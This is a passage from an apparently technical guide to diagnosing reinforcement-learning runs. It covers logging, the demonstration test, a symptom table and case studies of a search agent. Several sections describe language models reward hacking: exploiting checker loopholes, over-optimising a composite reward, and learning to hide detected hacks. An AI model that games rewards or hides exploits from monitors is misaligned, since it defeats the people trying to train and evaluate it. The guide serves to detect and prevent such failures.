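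| Learned reward model | A KL penalty or gradient regularisation, and regular checkpoints scored by a held-out judge | The true reward peaks and falls while the proxy keeps rising | The reward model: add comparisons of the latest policy's responses, then train again from the original policy |
| Automatic checker with loopholes | Groups just large enough to contain successes, solvable problems in every batch, a cautious learning rate | Hacks spread quickly after a long quiet period | The environment: close the loophole itself, then resume from a checkpoint saved before the hacks spread |

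When the reward signal is exact, strong optimisation is fairly safe because the policy has no loophole to find with extra rollouts. In experiments by Booth and colleagues, the plain true reward was the best of the 107 rewards for both PPO and A2C, so it is worth trying before adding intermediate rewards. Nearly all of their participants added intermediate rewards too early.

For a hand-written dense reward, the designer should compare the candidate rewards again whenever the algorithm or the discount factor changes. Testing each candidate with a second algorithm also helps to show whether a reward is wrong or only hard to learn from, since these problems look alike on a learning curve. If the policy finishes the task with one algorithm but not the other, the reward may be fine but hard for the failing algorithm to learn from. If both algorithms settle on the same wrong behaviour, the reward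 probably favours it, and calculating the returns by hand will usually confirm this.

A learned reward model needs checking again after every substantial change to the policy, because its accuracy on the old policy's responses is weak evidence of its accuracy on the new policy's. Comparing the trained policy's responses with a reference policy's, as in reward repair, focuses the new judgements on behaviour that training has just made common.

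With an automatic checker, the designer should count hacks separately from the reward, because a hack and a correct solution can earn the same score. Asking the model is not a reliable way to find hacks. When the UK institute AISI asked models about their own attempted cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. A lower learning rate may delay hacking only because it slows all learning, which makes the run longer without improving the result. It is therefore more useful to compare two recipes by how many problems the model solves without cheating by the time hacking begins.

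## Diagnosing a training run and deciding what to change

The reward curve alone seldom shows why a training run went badly. A flat curve can mean a failed search, a reward that is too hard to learn from, a software fault or an unlucky random seed. The curve can also rise while the policy gets worse at the task. To tell these cases apart, the designer needs measurements from the whole run, which often can't be collected afterwards.

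### What to log from the first step

The most useful records are:

- the proxy reward, with a separate curve for each component if it has several
- a held-out measure of the true task
- entropy
- KL divergence from the reference policy
- the share of rollout groups with no reward differences, counting groups that all fail separately from groups that all succeed
- the spread of results across at least three random seeds
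- a sample of rollouts, including the highest-scoring ones, that somebody reads

Verma (2026) adds the size of the gradient and the share of responses in the wrong format. The book, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, covers several projects that trained language-model agents on a small budget. In Verma's experience, most failing runs show signs of trouble 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. Verma suggests a closer look when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps or KL divergence exceeds about 0.5, but calls these limits starting points. Low entropy can be productive, so unless a run has crashed outright, Verma stops it only when entropy is low, rewards barely differ and the held-out score has stopped improving.

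The held-out test has to be large enough to show real differences. At an accuracy of about 50%, the 95% margin of error is 16 percentage points with 36 questions, 4.4 with 500 and 3.1 with 1,000. The margin for a difference between two checkpoints is about 1.4 times as wide, although testing both on the same questions usually narrows it. Verma first used about 36 questions per dataset to choose between checkpoints of a search agent, and the best one scored 66.7% on TriviaQA. Two later tests with 500 questions gave 55.6% and 44.0%. Chance would rarely produce the 11.6-point gap between those two tests, so something else about them probably differed.

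Frequent testing matters too. In *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026) trained four models on rewards that ignored correctness, including one that penalised length. The length penalty helped at first because more responses finished within the test's limit of about 4,000 tokens. One 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 1.25% to 42.9%, while its share of unfinished responses fell from 98.3% to 47.1%. With further training, accuracy collapsed. Because the researchers tested every five steps, they could keep the best checkpoint, whereas a single test at the end would have shown only a failed run.

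Reading rollouts shows how a model reaches its answers, which an accuracy score doesn't measure. Verma describes two search agents with the same accuracy. One searches and answers from what it finds, while the other ignores the search tool and answers from memory. Only the first is likely to cope with unfamiliar questions.

### The demonstration test

The most informative test is to use the proxy reward to score an example of good behaviour, such as a person's demonstration, and compare its return with the trained policy's.

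| | Demonstration gets the higher proxy reward | Policy gets the higher proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Demonstration does the task better** | The search failed | The reward failed |
| **Policy does the task better** | The reward underrates the policy | No fault found, so try a better demonstration |

In CoastRunners, the circling boat outscored human players who finished the race, so the reward was misspecified. The cheetah on its back would score lower than a demonstration of normal running, so training had failed to find a higher-scoring behaviour.

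The comparison requires the policy's own return, which researchers often leave out. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined eight papers whose rewards included hints about how to drive, and found that only three reported the policy's return. Without it, readers cannot tell whether frequent collisions came from weak optimisation or a flawed reward.

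Designers can also run a version of this test before training. Knox and colleagues imagined one car that drives well but crashes halfway through its trip and another that stays parked. Seven of the nine published driving rewards they examined gave the crashing car the higher score.

Getting this order right is not enough. Suppose a completed 10 km trip earns 100 points, staying parked earns 0, and a crash halfway earns 50 points minus a penalty. With a penalty of 10, the crash earns 40, which is more than parking. A penalty of 60 corrects the order by lowering the crash's score to −10. But a car that completed one trip for every ten crashes would still score the same as a parked car, despite crashing every 6 km on average. For a car that crashes once every million kilometres to score the same as a parked one, the penalty would have to be 10 million.

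Knox and colleagues estimated this break-even rate for all nine rewards. Even under the strictest reward, driving scored at least as well as parking at a crash rate about 2,000 times their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. But with a realistic crash penalty, an agent that crashes often early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a competent policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

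The demonstration test can mislead in several ways:

- The demonstration may be poor. If a task earns 10 points minus 0.1 per second, a clumsy demonstration that takes 120 seconds earns −2, less than doing nothing. A skilled one that takes 40 seconds earns 6. The clumsy one would make the reward look faulty although its best policy is right.
- The discount factor can reverse the result. A demonstration that earns 100 points on its 200th step beats a policy that collects 0.4 on every step, by 100 to 80. With γ = 0.99, it loses by 13.5 to 34.6.
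- A learned reward model may misjudge a human demonstration because it looks unlike the responses in its training data.
- A win covers only the two behaviours in the comparison. A loophole that the policy has not found yet may outscore both.

Knox and colleagues describe a variant that avoids the problem of poor demonstrations. The designer takes one of the policy's own rollouts, changes it just enough to remove the bad behaviour, and scores both versions. If the original earns more reward, the reward function probably has a loophole.

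Even when the test suggests that the search is at fault, changing the reward may be the best remedy, for example if success is as rare as retrieving the amulet in NetHack.

### From symptoms to causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy flat from the start, nearly all groups fail | The policy never succeeds | Check that a correct answer earns the reward, then sample several hundred attempts per task | Demonstrations or easier tasks |
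| Proxy flat, nearly all groups succeed | The tasks are too easy | Measure the success rate for each task | Harder tasks |
| Proxy rises and then stalls, entropy falls, rollouts look alike | The policy stopped exploring too early | The demonstration test, plus runs with other seeds | Return to an earlier checkpoint and add entropy control |
| Entropy climbs and responses become incoherent | Too strong a push towards randomness | Continue from the same checkpoint without the entropy bonus | A weaker or adaptive bonus |
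| Proxy rises while the held-out score falls | Over-optimisation | The demonstration test, plus reading the highest-scoring rollouts | Repair the reward and resume from before the fall |
| Proxy stalls at a middling level and rollouts show an exploit | The policy is stuck in a mediocre exploit | Score the exploit, a demonstration and the best exploit anyone can construct | Close the loophole, then improve the search |
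| Held-out score falls, with format errors only in the held-out test | Training and testing format prompts differently | Compare the exact text that the model receives in each | Use the same formatting code for both |
| Reward stays flat with no error message | A software fault | Score known right and wrong answers, and check that rollouts come from the updated policy | Fix the fault before changing any settings |
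| Training is stable for a long time and then collapses | The learning rate is too high for a policy that has narrowed | Continue from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate | Reduce the learning rate gradually over the run |

A mediocre exploit is easy to misdiagnose because it combines a flawed reward with a weak search. In Çağatan and Zhao's Boat Race, completing laps earned slightly more reward than the trained models' back-and-forth loop, so the demonstration test would indicate a search failure. But a stronger search might find an exploit that earns more. Trying to construct that exploit by hand helps to show whether the reward needs repair first.

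Bugs can look like over-optimisation or under-optimisation. Irpan expected to reproduce a published algorithm in two or three weeks, but needed six because of bugs. He writes that when a reinforcement learning program performs no better than chance, he cannot tell whether the cause is a bug, bad settings or bad luck.

Verma gives several examples from language models. If the program that generates rollouts never receives the updated weights, the reward stays flat, as in under-optimisation. A checker that expects "0.5" may give no reward for the same number written as a fraction, and the demonstration test catches this immediately. If training and testing use different prompt formats, the reward can rise while the held-out score falls, which looks like over-optimisation.

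Compressing the model to generate rollouts faster can also distort training. When Verma stored the model's weights with 4 bits each, the probabilities of 18.6% of tokens fell below 0.8 times or rose above 1.2 times their original values. The usual clipping limits therefore affected these tokens even though the policy had not changed.

### A search agent that stopped exploring

Verma trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The model kept repeating the same queries and first guesses until the rollouts in each group earned similar rewards and training stalled. The run did not crash, and the reward could still look acceptable. If the decline was steady, entropy fell below the warning level of 0.10 at about step 186.

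Verma first tried adding an entropy bonus, but this caused the opposite problem, with entropy rising until the output was incoherent noise. A smaller bonus did not keep entropy steady either. Verma concludes that no fixed bonus can work, which is a strong claim to base on two settings. An adaptive bonus did hold entropy near its target in Jin and colleagues' experiments.

Clip-higher then delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Clip-Cov, which skips updates on the tokens that reduce entropy most, worked better. Entropy settled at about 0.73, then drifted down to about 0.64. Both values are far above the 0.188 at which the first version started, so an entropy level from one setup is a poor target for another.

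The benefit to accuracy is less certain. Verma reports that between steps 500 and 750, accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points on Natural Questions, a set of search-engine questions, and by 5.6 on TriviaQA. With 36 questions per dataset, those gains are three extra correct answers on Natural Questions and two on TriviaQA.

### The same agent with an exploitable reward

In another run, Verma's agent over-optimised a reward with five components. One measured how well the agent's answer matched the correct answer. Another rewarded answers that drew on the retrieved text, and the other three penalised excessive searches, repeated queries and malformed commands. Verma added the components up, so the agent could earn points for good search behaviour even when its answer was wrong.

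| Step | Training score | Exact answers on held-out questions | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | About 26.8% | Real improvement |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | About 19.9% | About 88% of answers drew on the retrieved text, but fewer were right |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Poor | Responses grew until they hit the length limit |
| 1,416 | Collapsed again | Poor | Verma had doubled the length limit |

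Verma first suspected the length limit, but doubling it did not prevent another collapse. The remedy was to make the points for search behaviour depend on the answer:

reward = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · B

F1 measures, from 0 to 1, how well the answer matches the correct one, and B is the total reward for search behaviour. A wrong answer now earns nothing for good searching, and a fully correct answer earns 73% of B.

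In an invented example, a careful attempt at a hard question has a 30% chance of being right and earns 0.1 for its search behaviour. A polished but less accurate attempt has a 20% chance and earns 0.4. Adding the components gives average rewards of 0.40 and 0.60, so training favours the polished attempt. The new formula gives 0.32 and 0.26, which reverses the order.

Verma reports that this stopped the hacking, and that a comparison run without the new formula did worse. However, the formula gives no signal if almost every answer is wrong. It also removes the penalties from wrong answers, so a failed attempt with fifty searches is penalised no more than one with two searches.

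### How well automatic detection works

People can read only a small share of rollouts, so researchers have tried to detect reward hacking automatically. In 2022, Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare a policy with a trusted one, a smaller model whose true reward is acceptable but not the highest. The detectors use either of two standard distances to measure how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in the same situations, and flag the policy when the difference is large.

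The table gives each detector's AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Average Jensen–Shannon distance | Average Hellinger distance | Range of Hellinger distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
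| Merging traffic, speed instead of commuting time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Covid policy, political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, and a designer would not know in advance which detector to rely on. A basic weakness is that a policy also moves away from the trusted policy when it improves. The figures are also imprecise. The first task had only seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, so 81.0% means that the detector ordered 17 of 21 pairs correctly.

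Two newer warning signs come from language models. In some of Verma's runs, the number of search turns per question rose sharply about 15 training steps before the reward fell. Verma used those same runs to set a warning threshold of 1.5 times the usual number. Zhang and colleagues divided each response's tokens into two or three groups, averaged the entropy in each group, and tracked how fast training reached new combinations of these averages. This rate surged around the time accuracy collapsed, though the surge was generally later and smaller in stronger models. Both findings describe runs that had already failed, so they do not show how often the same signs would appear in healthy runs.

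A detector is also safer as a monitor than as part of the reward, because penalising detected hacks during training can teach a model to hide them.

### What to change first

The order of changes matters because some make later ones harder to judge, or more dangerous:

1. **Measurements and software.** Every later comparison depends on these, and most checks take minutes. Verma likewise rules out faults in the data, reward, tests and software before questioning the algorithm.
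2. **The reward or environment**, if the demonstration test or the rollouts reveal a fault. A stronger search would only exploit the fault sooner.
3. **The tasks or starting policy**, if few groups have mixed outcomes. Changing the learning rate cannot help much when there is almost nothing to learn from.
4. **Exploration, then the learning rate and limits on change.** These matter once the reward is sound and the policy sometimes succeeds.
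5. **A larger model, more rollouts or longer training.** These take the most compute and make any remaining loophole easier to find.

Changing one thing at a time shows which change made the difference, but only with enough repeats. If 30% of runs fail by chance, as in Irpan's pendulum test, an unchanged setup has a 34% chance of succeeding three times in a row. That chance falls below 5% only at nine successes in a row. Comparing final scores usually requires fewer runs than counting successes and failures. The demonstration test is also worth repeating after each substantial change, because the reward and the settings affect each other.

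In Verma's first training run for a coding agent, a 14-billion-parameter model's entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and its responses shrank to about four tokens. Verma then added Clip-Cov and a KL penalty together. Entropy recovered, but the result does not show whether both were necessary. When a run is failing badly, making several changes at once may be the quickest way to rescue it, and the designer can then remove them one by one to see which are needed.

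Each later version had another problem. Entropy stayed stable but the reward declined. Once the reward improved, the model overfitted a small set of tasks. Training collapsed again with more tasks and a constant learning rate. The sixth version stayed stable for 146 steps but did not learn to solve the tasks. Verma concluded that the tasks were too hard for a model of that size, so it needed easier tasks or a better starting policy rather than more tuning.
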